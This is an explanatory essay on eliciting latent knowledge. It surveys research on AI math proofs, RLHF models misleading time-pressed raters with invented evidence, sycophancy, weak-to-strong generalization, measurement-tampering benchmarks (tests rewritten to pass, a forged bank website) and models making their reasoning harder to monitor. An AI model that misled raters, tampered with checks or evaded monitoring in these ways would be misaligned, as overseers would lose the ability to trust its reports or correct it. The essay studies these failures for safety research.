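OpenAI met this difficulty in February 2026, when it could not reliably tell its internal model's correct proofs from the incorrect ones. The model had attempted First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems from leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI had been confident about one proof that experts then judged incorrect, while at least five of the other attempts seemed likely to be right.

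Writing a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, avoids much of the difficulty of judging it. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-open problems. The model generated the arguments, and OpenAI helped write them up and formalize them in Lean.

The October release was far larger. OpenAI gave its unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. On average, each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

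Within a day of publishing its math papers, OpenAI withdrew three of them and revised fourteen more. The three were withdrawn because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit did, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

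The main shortage is time. If a specialist needed two weeks to referee each family of results, which is optimistic for a hard proof, the whole release would take one person about 14 years. The model's results took about 1,100 hours of computation, not counting failed attempts. Specialists also have to find the papers worth refereeing, and the list of abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one of them had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

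When a result has a Lean proof, a computer can do the labeler's job of checking whether the formal statement follows, and this takes no expertise. A person still has to judge whether that statement matches the paper's title, whether it is new and whether it matters. But the check lets people know that a theorem is true before any of them understands why, and the owner of the SmartVault wants the same sort of assurance that the diamond is still there.

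The vault has no such checker because a video, unlike a proof, doesn't contain all the evidence needed to judge what happened. Mathematics therefore provides striking examples of judges who lack time, expertise and perhaps concepts, but hardly any of judges who lack observations.

### What overseers can't see

Clear cases of missing observations are harder to find in current systems, mainly because developers record so much. When an AI agent edits files or runs programs, its commands can be logged, and someone who doubts the agent's report can read the log. OpenAI says that in one evaluation Astra was a third as likely as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to misdescribe its own capabilities and the tools it had. A user who can't see which tools a model has must take its description on trust, but OpenAI could count the false descriptions because it had set up the test and knew the truth.

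Logs leave out much of what a model computes. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read this text, or have other models read it, for signs of trouble. In tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring, OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The company says this is because Astra has more control over what it writes on simple tasks and solves problems in fewer written steps. It adds that Astra still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require.

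If the trend continued, reasoning that people can now read would happen only in activations, which they can't read. That would be like narrowing the camera's field of view. The current situation is still far from the perfect replay. The researchers running the test knew what the model was supposed to hide, and for most tasks they can still examine the result.

### Concepts from a chess program

Games offer the clearest example of concepts that humans lack. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for ideas that human players don't use. They looked for directions in the network's activations that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of the network could learn from examples of it and the idea was not already common in human games.

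The researchers then tested whether people could learn the ideas too. Four top grandmasters looked for the best moves in positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and then tried new ones. All four did better on the new positions than they had at the start. The sample was small, and practice may explain part of the gain. But the result suggests that even the world's strongest players could learn from the network's internals, and that people can pick up such ideas from examples without anyone putting them into words.

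So people can close a gap in concepts, at least in chess. But the researchers could treat AlphaZero's moves as correct, because game results had put its strength beyond dispute. AlphaZero and the grandmasters also worked from the same board, so the new concepts were about familiar pieces. The vault's owner in ELK would have neither advantage. People would have to learn the concept from the system whose honesty they are trying to check, and they would have nothing like the result of a game to show whether they had learned it correctly.

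Some of the October manuscripts might contain ideas that mathematicians lack. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its reply called at least one high-profile result a hallucination. Both reactions are hard to interpret. An expert may fail to follow a paper because it contains a new idea, contains a mistake, or is badly written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, according to Infobae, called some of the texts AI garbage, which suggests that they are badly written. The results most likely to contain ideas that mathematicians lack would be those that Lean has verified and specialists still can't explain after serious effort, which takes more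 than a few weeks.

### Training on approval

The closest existing thing to ELK's reporter is an assistant trained on human ratings, with text prediction taking the place of video forecasting. The reporter's answers don't change the labeler's view of the scene, but an assistant also writes the explanation that the rater reads. It can therefore gain approval by changing what the rater believes, as well as by predicting it.

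Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human feedback makes this happen. They used two tasks where they could establish the right answer independently. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question about it, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Three to five people without a time limit had determined the correct answer. In the second, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

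The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on rewards that stood in for human judgment. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models. One had learned from people who evaluated arguments about such questions with no time limit, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to a prompt and pick the better one. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 if it didn't, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote a couple of simple tests. This reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as another person's verdicts did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63.

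Then 35 freelancers and 10 students judged outputs from before and after the training, without being told which was which. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. Approval went up each time, while correctness hardly changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
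| Reading, evaluators without a time limit | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, people choosing between two answers were wrong more than half the time. For a fair comparison, Wen and colleagues computed the last column only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The evaluators tried hard, using the full three minutes on the reading questions for both versions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

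The outputs show how the training misled the evaluators. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but before training some of it was irrelevant, and some arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented statistics sounded authoritative. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the students relied more on their own tests, and incorrect programs passed those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

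### Objections to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the original paper's code and concluded that major bugs may account for a significant portion of its findings. They argue that the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well that its developers never intended. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims.

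This seriously weakens the numbers in the table. A model trained on a broken reward shows the effects of broken rewards, which developers with working ones might never see. Chandna and colleagues repaired only one experiment, so the others are in doubt rather than refuted. They also say they don't question the general claim that optimizing for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. But their critique removes a measurement of how strong that incentive is under normal conditions, in models that were small even in 2024.

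Wen and colleagues also trained a model with true correctness as the reward, instead of a reward that imitated human judgment. It became more accurate, and when it was wrong it misled people far less often. They take this as a sign that the flawed reward caused the problem, though the bugs complicate this comparison too.

Developers now often use automatic checks for mathematics and code. How well these checks work depends on how closely they match what people want. In the programming experiment, the flawed reward was itself an automatic check, which gave a program full marks for passing two simple tests. Thirty-four tests are a closer match, and a Lean proof of the right statement is closer still. Where a good check exists, the model gains nothing by exploiting the rater's lack of time or expertise, because the rater no longer gives the reward. No such check exists for whether a policy is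 wise, or whether a diamond is still there when every sensor has been fooled.

### Changing an answer to agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. It is more like simulating the labeler than the invented statistics are, because the model first gives its own answer and then moves toward the one the user seems to believe.

According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking only "Are you sure?" changes 4–11% of answers, and the effect can grow with each further turn of the conversation. The paper suggests that training on human ratings has taught models that agreement is rewarded and that a request to reconsider means the first answer was probably poor. This explanation fits the data but is unconfirmed, because the study did not examine the models' internals.

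Imitating writers could also explain why a model wavers when asked "Are you sure?" People ask this more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, and a model trained only to predict text could have picked up that pattern. Suppose people ask it after 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. A model that is 80% confident, at odds of 4 to 1, should then drop to odds of 4 to 3, or 57%. That inference is sensible in conversation but mistaken in an experiment where the researcher asks the question every time. Training on ratings would also make a model waver, so telling the two causes apart would require running the same test on a base model and on the assistant made from it.

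Models are somewhat selective about when they give way to a user. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested several of them with rebuttals ranging from a bare alternative answer to a complete argument. Longer arguments persuaded the models more often, whether or not the reasoning was correct. But for every model and every kind of rebuttal, models abandoned right answers less often than wrong ones. What a model had worked out about the question still influenced its answer under pressure, more than it would if the model were purely simulating the user.

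Telling a model to reason step by step may not reduce sycophancy. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this on open models such as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and it often made sycophancy worse, lowering accuracy by up to 6.4%. Prompting the models to consider that the question might contain false information raised accuracy by only 1.6% to 3.6%. Reinforcement learning aimed at the reasoning did better than both. These models are old, so the sizes of the effects may differ for current systems. Challenging an assistant is a poor way for an overseer to find out whether it was right, because the assistant might change its answer either to correct a mistake or to give in to the challenge.

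None of these results comes close to a success in the worst case, so the transfer test applies mostly to failures. The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment lacked only time, and people without a time limit had settled the answers. If training can exploit judges who are in a hurry, there is little reason to trust the same training with judges who could never find out the answer. But the bugs weaken the experiment, and therefore this argument. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model knew that its answers were wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model that argues well for the wrong option may have believed it, in whatever sense such a model believes anything, in which case it was hiding nothing. Sycophancy is better evidence on this point, since a model that answers correctly and then retracts has produced the right answer at least once. But that model can read the user's opinion in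 the conversation, whereas the SmartVault's reporter would have to infer the labeler's.

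## Does a strong model copy the errors of a weaker supervisor?

Tests of sycophancy measure how easily a model gives way to a person in conversation, while ELK is about what a model learns when flawed labels are its only training signal. Studying this requires a labeler who is often wrong, a model that could do better, and a set of correct answers. These are hard to find together because when people know less than the model, nobody has the correct answers. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI got around this by using a small language model as the labeler instead of a person.

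### A small model in place of the person

The researchers first fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers to half of a dataset. The supervisor then labeled the other half and got many of the examples wrong. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels. They called the resulting score the ceiling, which represents what the student could do with its full capabilities. All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest had taken about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

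The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 30 points, or 50% of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, would score 60% and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues call it weak-to-strong generalization when a student does better than its supervisor.

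Calculating this number requires correct labels, both to train the ceiling model and to grade all three models. The owner of the SmartVault has no correct labels for undetectable thefts, so she couldn't calculate it for the questions she most wants answered.

### Language, chess and human preferences

Burns and colleagues used three kinds of task. The results below are for ordinary fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels.

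| Task | What the student had to predict | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Yes/no answers from 22 public datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and science | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess | The best first move in a puzzle | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when the student was only somewhat larger |
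| Reward modeling | Which of two ChatGPT replies a human labeler preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Students outscored their supervisors in nearly every setting, which we wouldn't expect if training on labels simply taught a model to reproduce them. But the chess results got worse as the student got larger, and some students with much weaker supervisors played worse than the same model without fine-tuning. A student can therefore outscore its supervisor and still lose ability in training.

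On chess puzzles, bootstrapping improved the results, especially for the larger students. In this method, the smallest model labeled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labeled new puzzles for one larger still, and so on up to the largest. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

Reward modeling is the closest of the three to how developers train assistants, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. First training the students to predict the text of the conversations, without using the preferences, raised the share of the performance gap they recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

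The "correct" labels in reward modeling are human preferences, though. A student that recovered the whole gap would be very good at predicting which reply a person will choose, as a human simulator would be. The low score therefore shows how badly a small model passes on people's preferences and has little bearing on whether the student would report a fact those people had missed.

The language tasks have right answers that don't depend on a rater, at least in subjects such as science. But people could check those answers, so the students' success on them is weak evidence about the worst case.

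### When students copy and when they don't

With unlimited training data, a student that fits the supervisor's labels perfectly must copy every mistake. Real training stops long before that. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy against the true answers often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training set. The student seems to have learned the task early and the supervisor's mistakes later.

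To measure how much this hurts performance, Burns and colleagues used the true answers to stop training at the best moment. Compared with training to the end, this recovered about 5 points more of the gap in reward modeling and about 15 points more on the language tasks. Developers who have no true answers can only use the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop. On the language tasks, stopping when the student agreed best with held-out supervisor labels recovered about 10 points less than stopping with the true answers.

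Another way to detect copying is to measure how often the student and the supervisor agree. If the supervisor is right on 70% of yes/no questions, a perfect student would agree with it on 70% of them. Agreement above 70% means the student is repeating some of the supervisor's mistakes. In ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on all three kinds of task.

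However, larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. A small model's errors are probably harder to imitate than a person's, so the trend may not hold for human supervisors.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied the kind of error while keeping the number of errors the same. They started from correct labels and flipped just enough to match a real supervisor's accuracy. In different versions, they flipped labels at random, on the longest texts, on the shortest texts, on the examples where the ceiling model was least confident, or on those where it was most confidently right. The results differed greatly between versions. With random flips, the student often kept improving throughout training, because the errors had no pattern to learn. When they flipped the labels on the longest texts, the student began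 to fit the mistakes much sooner.

This last case looks more like ELK than the main experiment does. The labels are true except on long texts, much as a human simulator's answers are true except when the evidence would fool the labeler. (Some studies of models' internal states use a similar design, in which a keyword triggers the errors.) The exception for long texts is very easy to learn. The other exception requires a model of the labeler, but a system pretrained on human writing already has much of one.

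### A loss that lets the student disagree

Burns and colleagues also tried to stop the copying by changing the loss. The usual loss penalizes the student for departing from the supervisor's label. The new one, which they call a confidence loss, adds a second term that rewards the student for sticking to its own answer:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer as a firm yes or no)

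CE is cross-entropy, the same logarithmic penalty used in pretraining, and α sets how much the student's own answer counts. This weight starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learns what the task is from the supervisor's labels before its own answers begin to count.

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer an 80% chance of being correct and the student gives it 30%, which is treated as 0%. At α = 0.75, the two terms together act like a single label of 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 0%, or 20%. Training therefore lowers the student's estimate from 30% toward 20%, whereas the ordinary loss would raise it toward 80%.

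With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Most of the improvement came from repeating fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few settings, the student matched the true answers more often than the labels it was trained on. When the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, the method did a little worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

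The confidence loss has a practical limitation, because its cutoff between "yes" and "no" relied on knowing that about half of the examples were positive. A more serious problem for ELK is that the loss strengthens whatever answer the student already leans toward. If that answer is better than the supervisor's, the student improves. But if a reporter's first guess about a scene is the labeler's conclusion that the diamond is on its pedestal, both terms push toward that answer, and the confidence loss only makes the reporter surer of it.

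The most extreme test of imitation gives some support to this worry. When every question included the supervisor's verdict, ordinary fine-tuning recovered essentially none of the gap. The confidence loss recovered 4.6% on average, compared with around 80% on the original tasks. It still helped on several tasks, though the results varied a good deal.

A student that repeats its supervisor's mistakes may still represent better answers internally. For some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned students on the supervisor's labels, then trained a linear probe (a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations) on true answers. The probe was right 78% of the time, noticeably more often than the students' own answers. A probe on the same models before fine-tuning reached 72%, and full fine-tuning on true labels reached 82%. So training on flawed labels made the truth easier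 to read from the activations, though it also taught the students some of the supervisor's errors. Training the probe required true labels, which the vault's owner doesn't have.

### Was the answer already in the training text?

Because of pretraining leakage, fine-tuning may only have had to bring back human answers that the students had already read. One sign of this is that on many of seven language tasks, the largest models did about as well with a prompt containing five correctly answered examples as they did with fine-tuning. Small models did badly with such prompts. Burns and colleagues, who ran the comparison, suspect that prompting works especially well for questions that resemble the pretraining text. The problem was milder for the chess tasks. The models had read many games during pretraining, all between players rated at least 1800, but those games record the moves people made,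 which are often not the best ones.

In the experiment with AlexNet's labels, which avoided this leakage, the larger DINO student recovered 41.5% of the gap. A smaller student, based on the ResNet-50 network, reached 60.7% accuracy, compared with 56.6% for AlexNet and a ceiling of 63.7%, so it recovered 57.8% of the gap. Weak supervision can therefore elicit knowledge that no human label had put into words, at least where people can check the answers.

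Another appendix is directly relevant to the original plan for ELK, in which people label only the scenes they understand, because its labels are all correct but cover only easy cases. The researchers fine-tuned models on chess puzzles rated below various cutoffs between 800 and 1300, then tested them on puzzles of all difficulties. The models improved on average, often on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, but on puzzles rated 2000 and above they did about as well as before or slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well, though adding harder examples generally improved the results.

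The chess result is a failure under favorable conditions, since the labels were all correct and the models had read about chess. For the worst case, that makes it more worrying than the successes are reassuring. A model that plays the hardest puzzles slightly worse after studying easy ones has probably learned to play in the style of easy puzzles, where the obvious move wins. This isn't evidence of dishonesty, but a reporter trained only on obvious thefts might fail in a similar way.

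### Why disagreement can measure the gain

If the student's improvement comes from not copying mistakes, then the amount by which it fails to match its labels should say something about how much it improved. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a precise version of this for tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference:

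student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

If the supervisor's error is 0.50 and the student's answers still differ from the supervisor's by 0.20 after training, the student's error is at most 0.30.

The proof is a form of Pythagoras' theorem. Think of every possible way of answering all the questions as a point in space. The student can't reach every point. If training adjusts only the last layer of the network, the points it can reach form a flat sheet. The supervisor's answers are a point somewhere off the sheet, and training on them takes the student to the nearest point on it. Suppose the true answers are also a point on the sheet. Then the supervisor, the student and the truth make a right-angled triangle, with the right angle at the student. The squared distance from supervisor to truth is therefore the sum of the other two squared distances,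 so the student is closer to the truth by exactly the amount of the disagreement. (The theorem also covers sheets that are curved in certain ways or have edges, as long as the set is convex, and then the gain can be larger than the disagreement.)

By the theorem, a student that can reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly gains nothing over the supervisor, because its closest fit to those answers has zero disagreement with them. A language model whose activations represent both what is true and what a labeler would think could learn to give either the true answers or the labeler's, and training on the labeler's answers would teach it to give the labeler's.

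Charikar and colleagues tested the relation on artificial data, where the gain matched the disagreement almost exactly, and on predicting properties of molecules such as solubility. In the molecule experiments, the student was a network pretrained on chemical structures, and its supervisors were much smaller networks with very little pretraining. On one dataset, the best supervisor's error minus the disagreement was 0.90, but the student's actual error was 1.07. The simple version of the theorem assumes the student can represent the true answers exactly, and this student presumably couldn't. Still, the student with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest actual error.

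In the reverse setup, where a network with poor features learned from one with good features, the disagreement measured how much accuracy the student lost. A smaller network can also be the better one, since it learned more useful features than the larger network when there was little pretraining data. A student that disagrees with its labels may therefore be more or less accurate than they are, and we can't tell which without knowing something about the quality of its features.

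The result covered only numerical predictions, whereas most of the experiments involve choosing between answers. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to a broad family of losses that includes cross-entropy, and so to classification. For students whose reachable points don't form a convex set, which they say is true in most practical situations, they show that a similar relation holds for a mixture of several strong models, with an extra error that shrinks as the mixture includes more models.

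### Where the student's advantage comes from

All of this assumes a student with good features, which come from pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much pretraining a student needs. They took 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models, saved at different stages of pretraining. They trained a linear classifier on each version's activations to predict which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless, using labels from models with about a billion parameters.

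Early versions of the student models did poorly, and roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia failed to outperform the supervisor. With more pretraining, the students improved, passed the supervisor, and then leveled off with some fluctuation. How well a linear probe could read the relevant concept from a version's activations predicted its success better than its pretraining loss did.

Yao and colleagues also give a mathematical account, using a much simplified model where learning a concept means finding one direction in a high-dimensional space. A student that starts from a random direction makes almost no progress on a hard concept, even with correct labels. Pretraining starts it close enough to the right direction that the pull toward the truth is stronger than the supervisor's bias. The student then improves until its accuracy reaches a limit. Part of the remaining error grows with the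 square of the supervisor's bias, so doubling the bias quadruples that part.

The theory assumes an informative supervisor, meaning one whose labels point roughly in the right direction and whose bias is small enough. An ELK labeler is right about every training scene and then completely wrong about undetectable thefts, and the theory doesn't cover a student trained by such a labeler. The experiments used preferences between replies, as in OpenAI's reward modeling, so the ground truth is again a judgment about which reply is better. Pretraining on human text also improves both a model's grasp of the world and its grasp of what people will say about it, and the experiments can't separate these two effects.

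### Sensors that can be fooled

In the SmartVault example, the problem starts when the camera no longer shows what is in the room. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces test cases with this structure. In measurement tampering, an AI system manipulates several measurements of an outcome so that the outcome appears to have been achieved. For example, a coding model might change the tests so that they pass and leave the program broken.

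Each example in their datasets consists of a text, several yes/no measurements and a hidden fact about what really happened. In the simplest dataset, the text is a short Python program in which a vault is a list containing a "Diamond" object. A protector and a robber each take a few actions, and then three checks test the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether printing the vault's contents shows the word "Diamond". The robber might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code rewrites the remaining two checks so that they always pass. All three measurements are then positive even though the diamond is gone, which the researchers call a fake positive.

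The training data includes 5,000 "trusted" programs, built only from simple actions, in which the measurements always match the truth. Of the other 20,000 programs, which are "untrusted," 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, and the rest have at least one negative measurement. A model first learns to predict the measurements, as ELK's predictor does with video. The researchers then try to turn it into a classifier for whether the diamond is there, without any true labels for the untrusted programs. "The diamond is there" and "all the checks pass" fit the trusted programs equally well, just as the direct translator and the human simulator fit the same training scenes.

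Roger and colleagues scored each classifier by the chance that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one. A classifier that knew only that all the measurements were positive would score 50%. They tried several ways to do better, including these:

- Train a probe to recognize examples where the measurements contradict each other. A failed attempt at tampering may fool only one or two checks, and a successful one may look similar inside the model.
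- Train a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives look stranger than real ones.
- Remove from the activations the direction that encodes "all the measurements are positive", and then train a probe on the trusted examples.

On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. According to the paper's text, none came close to a classifier trained on the true answers, but according to its summary table, all four did. The second dataset has stories about an AI that must reach a profit target, and in some of them it plans to forge the bank's website to deceive an auditor. GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the ground-truth labels. Looking for contradictory measurements worked best there but was far from perfect, while a classifier trained on the true answers was nearly perfect. Probes trained only on trusted stories sometimes scored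 well below 50%, rating the fakes above the real successes.

The same technique also helped on a third, rather convoluted dataset about edited texts. On the fourth, about programs that pass their tests but are wrong, the simple baselines did better than the new techniques, but no method did well. The models also had trouble predicting the test results, so the classifiers may have done poorly partly because the models lacked the relevant knowledge.

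This benchmark is closer in structure to ELK than experiments in which small models supervise large ones, because tampering makes the training signal systematically wrong and the trusted examples can't reveal this. But its successes depend on conditions that wouldn't hold if the tampering were perfect. Measurements contradict each other only when some tampering fails, and the researchers wrote the tampering themselves, using tricks they understood. In the diamond programs, the truth is also a simple fact about a list. The failures on the stories are harder to dismiss, because probes trained on the trusted examples learned something other than the truth, even though the truth was easy to read off given true labels.

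### Telling the model who is grading

A developer who knows the labels are flawed could tell the model so during training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a paper from August 2026, proposes attaching to each training example a plain description of whoever judged it. When the model is used, it is given a description of an ideal judge instead. The hope is that the model learns how its answers should depend on the judge and can then work out what to say to a judge better than any described in training.

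The paper reports two small experiments with deliberately bad feedback. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted answers. Each answer came from one of four editorial profiles, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, which was named in the prompt. At test time the label was "unbiased". In the second, they trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The prompt included the evaluator's level of suggestibility, and the reward for agreeing with a wrong answer depended on that level. At test time the label was 0%, a level that never appeared in training.

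In both experiments, one comparison group got no labels, and another got labels shuffled so that they no longer matched the examples.

| | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | Before any training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed on political questions | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| False-positive rate on addition | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy on addition | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |

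The labels helped in both cases, and the shuffled labels show that extra words in the prompt weren't the reason. But the political model was still much less even-handed than before it was trained on slanted answers, although it refused less often. The judge was an AI model from the same family as the model that wrote the training answers, so it might have favored those answers. In the addition experiment, the model learned to use the label in only six of the nine training runs and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

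The untrained model's accuracy and false-positive rate add up to exactly 100%. This suggests that the false-positive rate is a share of all questions and that the model's only mistakes were accepting wrong sums. It may have accepted every sum it saw.

Neither experiment required the model to go very far beyond its training. Unbiased writing lies between the moderate progressive and moderate conservative profiles, so the first experiment was closer to interpolation than to extrapolation. For addition, the reward for correctly rejecting a wrong sum was 1, and the reward for accepting it was a number between 0.5 and 1.5. If the researchers drew that number uniformly, and ignoring two adjustments they made to the reward, accepting and rejecting earned the same reward on average. Training without the label would then have given a model no incentive to reject wrong sums. With the label, rejecting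 them would have earned more in half of the training examples, and the model only had to continue that pattern.

In the worst case of ELK, no such pattern exists. Developers could label each training scene with the number of cameras and the observer's skill, then ask at the end for the answer of an observer who sees everything. But every observer in training would have missed a perfect replay. A reporter that took the final label to mean "say what is true" would therefore have received the same training rewards as one that took it to mean "say what the best-equipped person would conclude". The addition experiment avoids this problem because anyone, including the model, can work out that 3 + 4 is 7.

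## Do probes of a model's internal states find what is true or what people would say?

The owner of the SmartVault could train a probe on the predictor's activations instead of relying on what the AI system says. OpenAI's experiments gave some reason for hope, since linear probes on the weakly supervised students gave better answers than the students did. But people can only check a probe on questions whose answers they know, and on those questions the truth and what a person would say are nearly always the same.

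Suppose a test has 400 yes/no questions, and well-informed people would get 95% of them right. One probe reads a noisy version of the truth and is right 80% of the time. Another reads a noisy version of what people would say and matches their answers 82% of the time. The second probe is then right on 82% of the 380 questions that people get right and 18% of the 20 they get wrong, or 78.8% overall. That is only 1.2 points below the first probe, and chance alone moves a score on 400 questions by about two points. The probes differ clearly only on the 20 questions that people get wrong, and to grade those, researchers must know the answers better than well-informed people do.

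Some tasks have no such questions. Probes are commonly tested on film reviews, and whether a review is positive depends almost entirely on what readers would say about it.

### A probe that needs no labels

In their 2022 paper on latent knowledge, which came before the work on weak supervisors, Burns and colleagues proposed a probe that learns without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a clear yes/no question can't have both answers. It works as follows:

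1. Write out each question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. Otherwise the most obvious difference between the two would be the last word.
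4. Train a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability that the statement is true. Call it p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.

Training minimizes this loss, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. On its own it would be satisfied by a probe that answered 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalizes hedging. Some examples for the question about cats:

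| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A probe that labels "cats are mammals" true gets the same CCS loss as the opposite probe, which labels it false. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues scored both assignments on the test set and reported the better one. They also describe how, in principle, statements joined by "and" could be used to identify the "yes" group without labels.

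They tested six language models on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging reviews, identifying topics and choosing the ending of a story. The averages leave out one model, T0, because it had already trained on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers, without examples (zero-shot) | 62.8% |
| The same, adjusted so that each answer comes up equally often | 67.2% |
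| CCS | 71.2% |
| A probe trained on the right answers | 83.7% |

CCS gained four points over the adjusted answers, about a quarter of the gap between them and the probe trained with labels. A probe trained on one task also tended to work on others. Training on Amazon reviews gave an average accuracy of 71.8% across the datasets, slightly better than training on each dataset separately. Burns and colleagues take this as evidence that models may have a representation of truth that doesn't depend on the task. A representation of what people would say needn't depend on the task either, so the result fits both explanations.

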